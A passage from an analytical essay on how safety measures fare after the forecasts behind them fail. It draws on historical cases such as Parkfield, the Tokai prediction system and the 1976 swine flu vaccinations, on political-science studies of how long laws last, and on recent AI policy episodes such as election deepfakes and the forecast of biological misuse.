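Browning was an outsider, but in the 1970s many seismologists also expected to be able to predict earthquakes soon. In 1975 Chinese officials warned the people of Haicheng, some of whom refused to leave because of a string of false alarms. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck the next day. According to Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors*, just over 2,000 people died in a disaster that could have caused 150,000 casualties. At about the same time, the Caltech seismologist Jim Whitcomb saw what looked like a warning pattern in the speed of seismic waves near Los Angeles. LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists* reports that he issued a forecast, which he preferred to call "a test of a hypothesis", but the earthquake did not come.

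The most careful attempt to predict an earthquake was at Parkfield, a tiny settlement on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. The seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as early and calculated that the next was due in about 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. In April 1985 the director of the US Geological Survey issued a public forecast with a probability above 90%. California's emergency office later mailed a brochure about the forecast to more than 122,000 households.

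That confidence came from assuming the gaps were regular. If earthquakes had come at random with the same average gap, the chance of one between April 1985 and the start of 1993 would have been only about 30%.

The USGS and its partners surrounded the fault at Parkfield with instruments to record the earthquake and any sign that preceded it. In October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 shock, they gave a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within three days, and the state warned the public. The earthquake did not happen, and the main forecast expired a few weeks later. An expert panel then reviewed the project and recommended continuing it, because a magnitude 6 earthquake was still going to happen at Parkfield and no other site offered such a good chance of recording one at close range.

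The Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years late. The instruments recorded it in exceptional detail and detected no clear warning sign beforehand. Monitoring had continued after the forecast that justified it failed, and it then produced some of the best evidence against the hope of predicting earthquakes shortly before they happen. A recording of the earthquake was as valuable in 2004 as it would have been in 1988. The brochure's safety advice was also still good, but the brochure had no comparable second use.

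### Japan's law for a predictable earthquake

In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi argued that the fault beneath Suruga Bay, south-west of Tokyo, had not slipped in the great earthquakes of the 1940s and could produce an earthquake of about magnitude 8 at any time. The predicted earthquake became known as the Tokai earthquake. Japan's parliament responded in 1978 with the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act, which assumed that scientists would detect warning signs before the earthquake struck. The main evidence for this assumption was that surveyors had measured the ground tilting shortly before the 1944 earthquake.

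The Japan Meteorological Agency monitored the region with a dense network of instruments. If the instruments showed something abnormal, a small committee of experts would meet, and the prime minister could declare an emergency that would stop trains, close schools and banks, and move people away from the coast. A related 1980 law funded stronger public buildings and other works in the region, and parliament renewed it repeatedly.

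No prime minister ever made the declaration, so the system produced no false alarms or correct warnings. The forecast was for an earthquake "at any time", so there was no deadline after which it could be judged wrong. Earthquakes outside the area covered by the 1978 law damaged the system's credibility. One in Kobe killed more than 6,000 people in 1995, and the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 in 2011. Neither came with a warning that would have allowed evacuation hours or days ahead, but defenders could argue that these earthquakes did not test the system because of where they happened.

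In 2017 a government panel concluded that science could not predict earthquakes with the certainty that the emergency measures required. The 1978 law remained in force, but from November 2017 the agency stopped preparing for a Tokai prediction and began issuing notices about the whole Nankai Trough, the much longer fault zone that includes the Tokai section. In these notices the agency says only that a great earthquake has become more likely than usual. It issued its first advisory in August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu, when the chance of a great earthquake within a week had risen from around 1 in 1,000 to around 1 in 200. It lifted the advisory a week later, and people had mostly gone about their lives with some extra care.

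The Tokai prediction system lasted thirty-nine years without predicting anything, and its survival is not obviously a success. Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued in Nature in 2011 that attention to Tokai had encouraged people elsewhere to think they were safe. Japan could have dropped the emergency declaration much sooner, since it could help only if the scientific assumption behind it was right, whereas the stronger buildings will help whenever an earthquake comes.

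### American energy measures

After the oil shock of 1973–74, American officials widely expected oil to become scarcer and more expensive for the rest of the century. President Carter warned in April 1977 that the world could use up all its proven reserves by the end of the 1980s if consumption kept growing by 5% a year. Consumption did not keep growing that fast, and companies kept finding more oil. Congress adopted two measures that fared very differently when prices fell.

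The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 required each carmaker's new passenger cars to average 18 miles per gallon in 1978, rising to 27.5 in 1985. The Energy Security Act of 1980 created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidise oil and gas made from coal and shale. Congress initially gave it roughly $20 billion and envisaged up to $88 billion. The corporation's production target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992.

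Synthetic fuel made commercial sense only if oil stayed expensive, but the price of oil fell from more than $30 a barrel in 1981 to under $15 for much of 1986. Companies abandoned their projects, and the corporation came nowhere near its targets. Scandals and resignations also left its board unable to make decisions for much of 1984. Congress took back most of the money in 1985 and abolished the corporation in 1986. Some supporters had valued it as insurance for national security, and it still had some value as insurance when oil was cheap, but billions of dollars a year was too much to pay when the danger seemed to be receding.

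Ford and General Motors also asked for relief from fuel economy standards, and the government lowered the standard from 27.5 to 26 miles per gallon for 1986, as the 1975 law allowed. Chrysler, which had already spent heavily to meet the original standard, objected to the change. The standard was back at 27.5 by 1990 and stayed there for two decades, partly because Congress forbade the regulator to spend money on raising it between 1995 and 2001. A new law in 2007 required higher standards, by which time legislators were also worried about imports and climate change.

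The standards had two advantages over the corporation. They cost the government very little, since carmakers and their customers paid, and a more efficient car saves its owner some money even when petrol is cheap. But the standards could still be weakened. In 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing them to zero, though they remained law.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, or DNA from tumour viruses, might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health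 (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976, prohibiting some experiments and requiring elaborate containment for others.

Nobody at Asilomar had named a year by which an accident would happen, so there was no date to miss. The feared harms did not appear, but that alone would have been weak evidence that the danger was small, since containment might have prevented them. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease met to review the laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* used in most of the work, and concluded that it was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. An experiment like this can show whether the harms failed to appear because the danger was small or because the precautions worked.

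NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the start of 1979 and had exempted most experiments within a few years. In 1982 its advisory committee considered making them voluntary, but they remained compulsory for institutions that received NIH money. The rules were easy to relax because they were an agency's guidelines. Congress had debated several bills in 1977 but passed none, and a statute containing the strict 1976 rules would have been much harder to change.

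Oversight continued after the original worry faded. The advisory committee turned to reviewing human gene therapy in the 1980s, and in 2019 NIH broadened its remit to new biotechnologies. The local biosafety committees that the guidelines required at each institution were still reviewing experiments more than 40 years after Asilomar.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza virus similar to one found in pigs. Tests suggested the virus had infected some 200 other soldiers. Scientists believed a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and feared another pandemic the following winter. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

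In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review written for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg found that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Officials heard "a strong possibility" and did not ask for numbers. They also did not seriously consider an expert's suggestion to make the vaccine, store it and wait to see whether the virus spread.

Vaccinations began on 1 October, after insurers refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress took on the liability. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the programme did not restart.

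If the pandemic had been under way, the side effect would not have been reason enough to stop vaccinating. The syndrome killed about 1 in 2 million people vaccinated, while the influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans. Counting only deaths, and assuming the vaccine worked perfectly, vaccination would have been worth the risk if the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1957 was above about 0.1%. Even the lowest of the experts' private estimates was 20 times that. By December, however, ten months had passed without an outbreak anywhere outside Fort Dix. The estimated chance of a pandemic should have been falling throughout that time, and a stockpile would have kept most of the protection without exposing anyone to the side effect.

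Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding everything at once in March and setting no point at which new evidence would make them reconsider. The programme's only options were to vaccinate everyone or stop. A bad surprise during a quiet autumn was enough to stop it, several weeks before the influenza season would normally have peaked.

### The cases compared

The table lists private and public measures in the New Madrid case separately because they fared so differently. "Running costs" are the costs to whoever had to maintain the measure.

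| Measure | Outcome | Second purpose? | Standing institution? | Low running costs? | Planned way to relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household kits, New Madrid | Mostly decayed within eight years | Yes, other disasters | No | Yes, but needed regular attention | No |
| School drills, Missouri | Still required by law | Yes, earthquakes at any date | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parkfield monitoring | Continued, and recorded the late earthquake | Yes, research | Yes | Fairly low | No, but experts reviewed it |
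| Tokai prediction system | Replaced after 39 years | Partly, through stronger buildings | Yes | No | No |
| Fuel economy standards | Lowered, restored, later raised, then stripped of fines | Yes, savings and later climate | Yes | Yes for government, no for carmakers | Yes |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Abolished after six years | Weak, national security | Yes | No | Only a closing date in the 1990s |
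| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Relaxed, with oversight bodies kept | Yes, general laboratory safety | Yes | High at first, then lower | Yes |
| Swine flu vaccinations | Stopped after 11 weeks | No | No, a temporary campaign | No | No |

An institution seems to protect a safety measure mainly when the institution has reasons to exist beyond the forecast. The USGS could go on studying the San Andreas fault after 1993, and the NIH committee could turn to gene therapy. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a board, a staff and a great deal of money, but it was designed for expensive oil, had little to do otherwise, and did not survive.

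A failed forecast also rarely ended a measure directly. Side effects stopped the swine flu vaccinations, and insurance in New Madrid shrank after premiums rose. But the failed forecasts left supporters with little to say when another problem appeared. If influenza had been spreading in December 1976, the government would probably have explained the paralysis cases and continued vaccinating. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation comes closest to a measure ended by its failed forecast alone, though mismanagement made the decision to end it easier.

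For AI, the closest parallel to the swine flu programme is a general pause adopted because of a forecast for one particular year, since any harm it caused would be visible while the danger was not. Rules that require companies to secure their models or report accidents are more like the school drills. Government bodies that test AI models could resemble the Parkfield project, if their results would be useful whichever year dangerous capabilities arrived. The comparisons with earthquakes are limited because AI companies can lobby against safety measures, and AI can become more dangerous when a competitor stops taking precautions.

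The eight cases in the table also cannot be used to estimate how often safety measures survive a failed forecast. They are famous cases, and people remember measures that ended in embarrassment or lasted surprisingly long. The table would omit a regulation that lapsed quietly after a wrong forecast, or one that everybody kept without discussion. Hindsight may also affect the ratings, since it is easy to find a second purpose for a measure once one knows that it lasted. Two of the forecasts gave no date that could be missed. The cases can show how a measure may last or fail, but estimating a survival rate would require studies that follow all the laws or programmes from a given period.

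## How often laws and programmes last, and what ends them

Researchers have followed large groups of laws and programmes over decades and counted how many lasted. A measure's *durability* is how long it stays in force and keeps working. Most of these researchers observe only whether a measure is still in force, because that is much easier to check than whether anyone obeys it.

### Programmes that end and laws that Congress repeals

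In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that when the US government closed an agency, other parts of the bureaucracy took over its programmes. For years afterwards, scholars assumed that governments almost never end a programme, according to *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, by Eric Patashnik and Julian Zelizer. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tested this assumption in 2010 by following federal programmes after enactment. Summarising their results on a Niskanen Center podcast, Patashnik said that a programme has a 4–5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years, including a 1% chance of ending outright, and that about 15% of programmes end within 20 years.

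A 4–5% yearly risk of alteration adds up to between a third and 40% over a decade, and a 1% yearly risk of termination adds up to about 10%. Most programmes therefore get through their first ten years unaltered, and alteration is at least three times as common as termination in that time. If only 15% of programmes are terminated within 20 years, the yearly risk of termination must fall to about 0.6% in the second decade. Berry, Burden and Howell also found that a programme's survival depends on how the balance between the parties in Congress changes after it is enacted.

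Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, catalogued 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. Without a count of the major laws that Congress could have repealed, this figure can't show the rate at which major laws are repealed. They built the list from old newspapers and reference books, so it leaves out laws that ended without much notice.

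To find out what shortens a law's life, Birkhead and Ragusa used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live with a disease. They found that repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority (LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, 2015). When the Republicans took over both chambers of Congress in 1995, a fairly typical increase in their unity (one standard deviation) would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

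How a law passes also affects how long it lasts. Patashnik told the podcast that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party supported than one backed by half of each party. Patashnik and Zelizer, however, cite research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that laws passed while one party controlled the government were more likely to keep their original form than laws passed under divided government. Both can be true, since Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments as well as repeals, and divided governments may pass untidy compromises that later need amending.

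In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Ragusa and Birkhead also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa dismisses most talk of fixing bad legislation as cover for partisan aims. If this is right, a failed forecast will rarely be the reason a legislature repeals an AI safety law, though it would help a party that already wanted repeal to justify it.

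Wartime laws are a partial exception, because Congress often repeals them soon after the war ends. Of the measures in these data, they come closest to having outlived their purpose, and their repeal suggests that legislators do act when a danger has obviously passed. As soon as the forecast date passed without an AI takeover, opponents of a pause adopted as an emergency measure would probably compare the pause to a wartime law. The comparison would be unfair, because the missed date would only make a takeover less likely than people had thought, whereas a peace treaty ends a war.

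Even a determined campaign for repeal often fails. Mayhew and Yan's *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (2025) used Ragusa and Birkhead's count of newspaper articles to identify the major campaigns since 1900 to repeal American domestic measures, and found only three. Opponents of Prohibition won in 1933, 14 years after ratification. Democrats attacked all or part of the Taft–Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law, in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980, but never repealed the clause they disliked most. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in 2017, after more than 50 votes against it in Congress.

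### Comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats

These figures show how long measures last but not how much difference adopting them made. If 80% of voters approve a law and it is still in force 40 years later, its popularity may be the reason, and a law that popular would probably have passed eventually anyway. To isolate the effect of adoption, researchers need to compare adopted policies with similar ones that were not adopted.

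Close votes work much like randomised experiments. A proposal that wins with 50.4% of the vote is about as popular as one that loses with 49.6%, and the difference may be due to the weather or to another contest on the ballot. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, explain that passing is effectively random near the threshold. Researchers using a regression discontinuity design estimate how later outcomes vary with the vote on each side of the threshold, then measure the jump at the threshold itself. Popularity hardly changes there, so a jump in later outcomes must come from passing.

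The method would fail if campaigners could arrange to win narrowly, or if the two groups differed in some other way. In their own data on local votes to fund land conservation, Gill and colleagues found that towns that narrowly passed a measure were socially and economically similar to towns that narrowly rejected one.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff applied this method to more than 800 policies on which US states had held close referendums since 1900 (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

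The day after the vote, all the winning policies are in place and none of the losing ones are, a gap of 100 percentage points. Over the century, the gap shrinks by about 20 points because winning policies lapse or are repealed, and by almost 40 because losing policies pass later. A law that narrowly fails is therefore much more likely to pass eventually than a law that narrowly passes is to lapse or be repealed.

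Gill and colleagues observed the early part of this catching up. Towns that had narrowly rejected a conservation measure later held about 0.5 more referendums on average, and passed about 0.28 more, than towns that had narrowly approved one. They concluded that supporters often reverse a first defeat. But the additional 0.28 measures offset only about a quarter of the one measure initially lost, so the result is consistent with Freitas-Groff's.

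Neither Freitas-Groff's ratings of the policies' importance nor official estimates of their cost to the state predicted how long they lasted, which suggests that they don't last just because they are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. However, policies persisted somewhat less if they directly affected many people or had attracted a lot of news coverage before the vote.

### Why policies persist

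Freitas-Groff argues that ballot results tend to last because people stop paying attention. Policies tend to reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high. After the vote, interest returns to normal, and few people will spend time and money trying to change the result, whichever way it went. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that having a policy built support for it.

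The second of those findings contradicts the popular theory of *policy feedback*, in which a policy, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. The usual example is Social Security, the American state pension, which is very hard to cut because it has millions of recipients. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argued that reforms last when they create groups with a stake in them, divide their opponents, and lead people or companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. Such an investment can lead a regulated company to defend a rule, as when Chrysler objected to weakening fuel economy standards that it had already paid to meet.

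The two accounts may apply to different measures. Freitas-Groff's result is an average over hundreds of state policies, many of which probably had no organised beneficiaries, whereas Patashnik studied large reforms that opponents kept attacking. Opponents would also keep attacking a pause on AI development, so it would need active supporters. A minor rule about reporting accidents is more likely to survive because people stop paying attention to it.

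Laws also last because several bodies must agree to repeal them. In the United States, these are normally the House, the Senate and the president. A measure that one person controls has much less protection. Since 1993, every president who took over from the other party has revoked or reinstated the rule that denies American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions.

Ragusa argues that repealing a law is harder than passing one, even though the formal procedure is the same. A new law's sponsors can adjust its terms and trade favours until they have enough votes. A simple repeal only restores the old policy, which leaves much less to bargain over. He and Birkhead examined every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals of existing laws.

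Beneficiaries can make repeal harder still. After the 2024 election, Ragusa predicted that two subsidy laws from 2022, one for semiconductor factories and one for clean energy, had a good chance of surviving a Republican Congress. Eighteen House Republicans had already asked their leader not to repeal the clean-energy tax credits "prematurely", because companies in their districts were receiving them. Having beneficiaries in Republican districts was apparently enough to prevent full repeal of the clean-energy law, but Congress ended or shortened many of the credits in July 2025.

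Many AI safety measures lack even that protection. Subsidies survive partly because repeal would take a lot from a few recipients and give a little to everyone else. A pause on AI development instead puts most of the direct cost on a few companies and spreads the benefit across everyone. Ending the pause would bring those companies large, immediate gains, while the people put at risk might not notice any change.

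### Weakening without repeal

*Erosion* is the weakening of a measure without formal repeal, through delay, lost funding, weak enforcement or rewritten terms. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that a new majority can deny a programme funding or pass a later law that leaves it without effect. Even the original supporters may change their minds. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and closed loopholes, but George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when it passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes as president.

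The Affordable Care Act has survived, but without some of its main provisions. Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, but then cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero. Congress also repealed a tax on expensive health plans and abolished a board meant to control costs, which Patashnik lists among the parts economists had considered most important for limiting spending. A study that recorded only whether the law was in force would count it as a complete success.

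Some measures create the pressure that weakens them. Béland, Rocco and Waddan (2019), in *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act*, call feedback self-reinforcing when it increases support for a policy and self-undermining when it reduces support. They found both in the Affordable Care Act. To explain how support drains away, they use the work of Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, who identified three mechanisms, each of which could affect an AI safety law:

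- Organised groups suffer losses they did not expect. A company might support a law requiring outside audits and turn against it when the audits delay every release by three months.
- The losses become concentrated and visible, so politicians can easily turn voters against the policy. Patients waiting for a medical AI system held up by a pause would make an effective television advertisement.
- Problems with the policy lead experts to look for alternatives. Better automated tests might make a licensing system look slow and clumsy.

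A missed date would especially strengthen the second of these, because voters accept losses more readily if they believe a disaster is close. Even with self-undermining feedback, opponents need an opportunity to end a policy, such as an election that changes who holds power.

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) gives policy analysts a checklist for spotting such problems before a measure passes. For example, Patashnik said on the podcast that a policy is likely to run into trouble if its benefits are spread thinly but it imposes large short-term losses on particular groups. It also helps if people can see the benefits, which is a problem for public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. AI safety measures have the same difficulty, since they succeed when the harm they are meant to prevent doesn't happen.

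The source of a programme's money also affects how long it lasts. Stuart Kasdin, who appeared on the same podcast, compared federal programmes that Congress funds through yearly spending bills with entitlements (payments guaranteed by permanent law) and tax breaks. Programmes that had to compete for money every year ended soonest, and those with a dedicated source of income tended to last longer. Science programmes ended sooner than he had expected. A government laboratory that tests AI models on an annual budget would be both a science programme and one that competes for money every year.

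### Why young measures are the most exposed

Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress is most likely to repeal a law within ten years of passing it. By Patashnik's account of their result, the probability of repeal rises for about a decade after the president signs the law, then drops sharply. Berry, Burden and Howell also found that programmes were much less likely to end once they had survived about a decade.

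Older programmes may appear safer partly because many of the fragile ones have already ended. Suppose half of all new programmes are fragile, with a 20% chance of ending each year, and the other half are robust, with a 1% chance. In the first year, 10.5% of all programmes end. After ten years, nearly nine out of ten fragile programmes have ended, and only about 3% of the remaining programmes end in the following year. The average risk has fallen by more than two thirds, although no individual programme has become safer.

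This sorting cannot explain why the risk of repeal rises at first, because removing the most fragile laws can only lower the average risk among those that remain. Changes in power probably explain the rise. The majority that passed a law is usually still in office a year later and doesn't want to repeal it, but after several elections the law's opponents may be in power. The law may still have had little time to gain supporters by then. The main benefits of the Affordable Care Act, for example, began three or four years after it passed, when some people had already lost insurance plans that did not meet the new rules.

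A safety law adopted in 2027 because of Christiano's takeover forecast would be about two years old when the forecast date passed in November 2029. Companies would have had little time to build their plans around it, and a new president and Congress would have taken office that January. If the law had instead been adopted because of Hubinger's forecast for 2036, it would be nine years old when that date passed. It would have had more time to gain supporters, but it would still be in its first ten years, when Congress is most likely to repeal a law.

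### What fading attention does after a missed date

How fading attention affects a measure depends on what the measure needs to continue. A statute stays in force until someone repeals it, so it is more likely to survive when people lose interest. A testing programme needs money every year, an inspection rule needs inspectors, and a company's voluntary promise lasts only as long as its managers honour it. If nobody is paying attention, the last three can stop working without anyone formally ending them.

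| Measure | What it needs to continue | If attention fades | If a missed date revives attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that companies follow without much supervision | No further decision | Stays in force | Opponents may try to repeal it |
| Law that depends on inspections | Staff and a willing regulator | Stays in force but weakens | Opponents may seek weaker enforcement |
| Government testing programme | Money every year | Loses funding to other projects | Legislators may question its purpose |
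| Voluntary company commitment | Managers who keep choosing it | May lapse or change quietly | Managers gain a public reason to drop it |

The entries in the table are inferences from the studies above, and the last row is the least certain because none of those studies follows company commitments. The revived attention in the last column could also help a measure if there were serious accidents in the years before the missed date, because its supporters could use the anniversary to ask for more money or stricter enforcement.

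When a programme needs yearly renewal, a missed forecast date can do more harm by slightly lowering the chance of renewal for many years than by sharply lowering it for one. Suppose a programme has a 95% chance of renewal each year, and so about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If a missed date lowers the chance of renewal to 80% for a single year, the ten-year figure falls to about 50%. If the missed date comes after the third year and lowers the chance to 90% for all the remaining years, the ten-year figure falls to about 41%.

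Fading attention also protects AI laws less reliably than it protects most state referendums. An ordinary policy drops out of the news after the vote and nothing brings it back, but a missed forecast date could put an AI law back in the news. Freitas-Groff found that policies lasted less well when they had attracted more news coverage, which suggests that this matters, though the difference was not large. He also found that states often repeal obsolete policies, so opponents will have a better chance of repeal if they can persuade legislators that the missed date has made a safety law obsolete rather than premature.

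None of these studies recorded whether a law was based on a forecast or whether the forecast came true. To measure the effect of a missed date, a researcher would need many laws adopted because of dated forecasts, and would compare those whose dates passed without the predicted event with similar laws whose dates had not yet arrived. Nobody in this literature has done that. The studies do provide a baseline for how often laws end, which matters because a law that disappears five years after its forecast fails might have disappeared anyway.

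Most of the evidence is also American. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in referendums abroad, but in a much smaller sample. Few countries make it as hard to repeal a law as the United States does. In Britain, a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons could repeal a pause within months of a missed date.

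## What has weakened AI safety measures so far

The studies of how long laws last did not record whether a motivating forecast came true, so the next best evidence is the short history of AI policy. Since 2023, governments and companies have withdrawn, delayed or rewritten many AI safety measures, and they have usually explained why in public. The dates given in a few AI warnings have also passed since then. If missed dates were already a serious threat to safety measures, the measures would tend to weaken after those dates, and at least some of the people weakening them would cite the missed dates as a reason.

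### Fakes in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people feared that convincing AI-made audio and video would disrupt them. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information, made worse by AI, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

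The predicted large-scale disruption of the 2024 elections did not happen. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content had made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

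Precautions could explain some of this. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But since August, anyone had been able to make such images with few restrictions using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. If refusals by careful companies had been preventing a disaster, much of it should have happened anyway through Grok. The same kind of comparison, with those who had not prepared, counted against the stronger Y2K warnings.

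States kept passing laws on deceptive AI content in campaigns after the forecast failed to come true. About 20 states had such laws by election day, and Public Citizen, a consumer group that tracks them, counted 28 during 2025.

California's laws on deceptive AI election content failed on legal grounds, not because of missed forecasts. On 17 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that let people sue over deceptive AI content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged it the same day. A federal judge blocked most of the law on 2 October because it probably violated freedom of speech. In August 2025 he struck it down, along with a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content. The companion law conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms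 from liability for their users' posts.

The judge's main objection was that the law restricted far too much speech. He first blocked it a month before election day, so his reason cannot have been that the election passed quietly. A disastrous election might have helped the state's case a little, since courts consider how badly a restriction on speech is needed.

### Biological misuse by 2026

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added suitable guardrails, which would make many more people capable of a large-scale attack. That period ended between July 2025 and July 2026.

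In his testimony, Amodei forecast a capability rather than an attack, and he attached a condition and a rather vague probability. The absence of a large-scale biological attack since then does not refute that forecast, although a critic could call the testimony a false alarm.

The best direct test of the capability is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 novices real laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With only nine successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect on completing the core tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance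 of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.6.

At the start of Amodei's window, then, AI was not supplying novices with all the missing pieces. The trial doesn't show whether it was doing so by the end, because the models of mid-2026 are far more capable than the ones Hong's volunteers used.

By then the condition had also stopped applying. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters against dangerous biological requests and tighter security for the model, because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone with basic technical training. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT's agent that July. Any lack of incidents since then could mean that the threat is weak or that the safeguards work. The trial is more informative, just as the recombinant DNA committee learned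 more from infecting mice than it would have from waiting for an epidemic.

The companies strengthened their biological safeguards as the date approached and passed. Each had based its rules on what its own models could do in tests, so neither had a reason to reconsider those rules in July 2026.

### The apparent slowdown of mid-2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself rapidly and leave its rivals behind, but the leading models were scoring about the same, the companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own specialities (post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White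 House adviser, wrote that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

Sacks did not deny that AI was improving, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that "this could change". However, no predicted date had passed. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of the kind he described, put the rapid take-off in 2027. It depicts the leading company as only three to nine months ahead of its rivals in 2025, so its readers would have expected close competition that August.

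Thirteen months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Sacks still has a point about the rivals, because in November Amodei described the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Self-improvement therefore seems to have begun without any one company pulling far ahead.

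Few if any safety measures appear to have ended because of the slowdown. The administration had already chosen its direction by July 2025, when its AI Action Plan described America as "in a race to achieve global dominance", according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, citing the race and the cost to companies of complying with 50 sets of rules. The following month Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks equated calls for more safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race. GPT-5 gave opponents of regulation a better argument for a position they already held. Ragusa says complaints about a law's performance have a similar effect in Congress.

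### The argument from failed prophecy

Marc Hyden's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, written for the free-market think tank R Street Institute in September 2026, makes an argument that will become more common if the forecast dates pass. Hyden begins with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly put the end of the world in December 2012, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". He then turns to Coxon and Hubinger and concludes that AI companies can and should regulate themselves.

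None of the AI forecasts Hyden quotes had come due. In one of them, Coxon is more specific than in his "end of the decade" post, saying that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", which gives the forecast until the end of 2027. Hyden is relying on other people's failures, and any list of past extinction prophecies is bound to consist of failures. The list does show that alarmed people are often wrong, which is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't help anyone judge that evidence. Believers in the Mayan date had no sound evidence for it, whereas the AI debate has Hong's trial and METR's measurements, which people can examine and dispute.

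Using the Thunberg example also repeats the mistake that newspapers made with *AI 2027*. In 2018 she shared an article reporting a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels over the next five years". The deadline for acting was 2023, and extinction would have followed at some unstated later time. That deadline may well have been too pessimistic, but humanity's survival past 2023 did not refute it.

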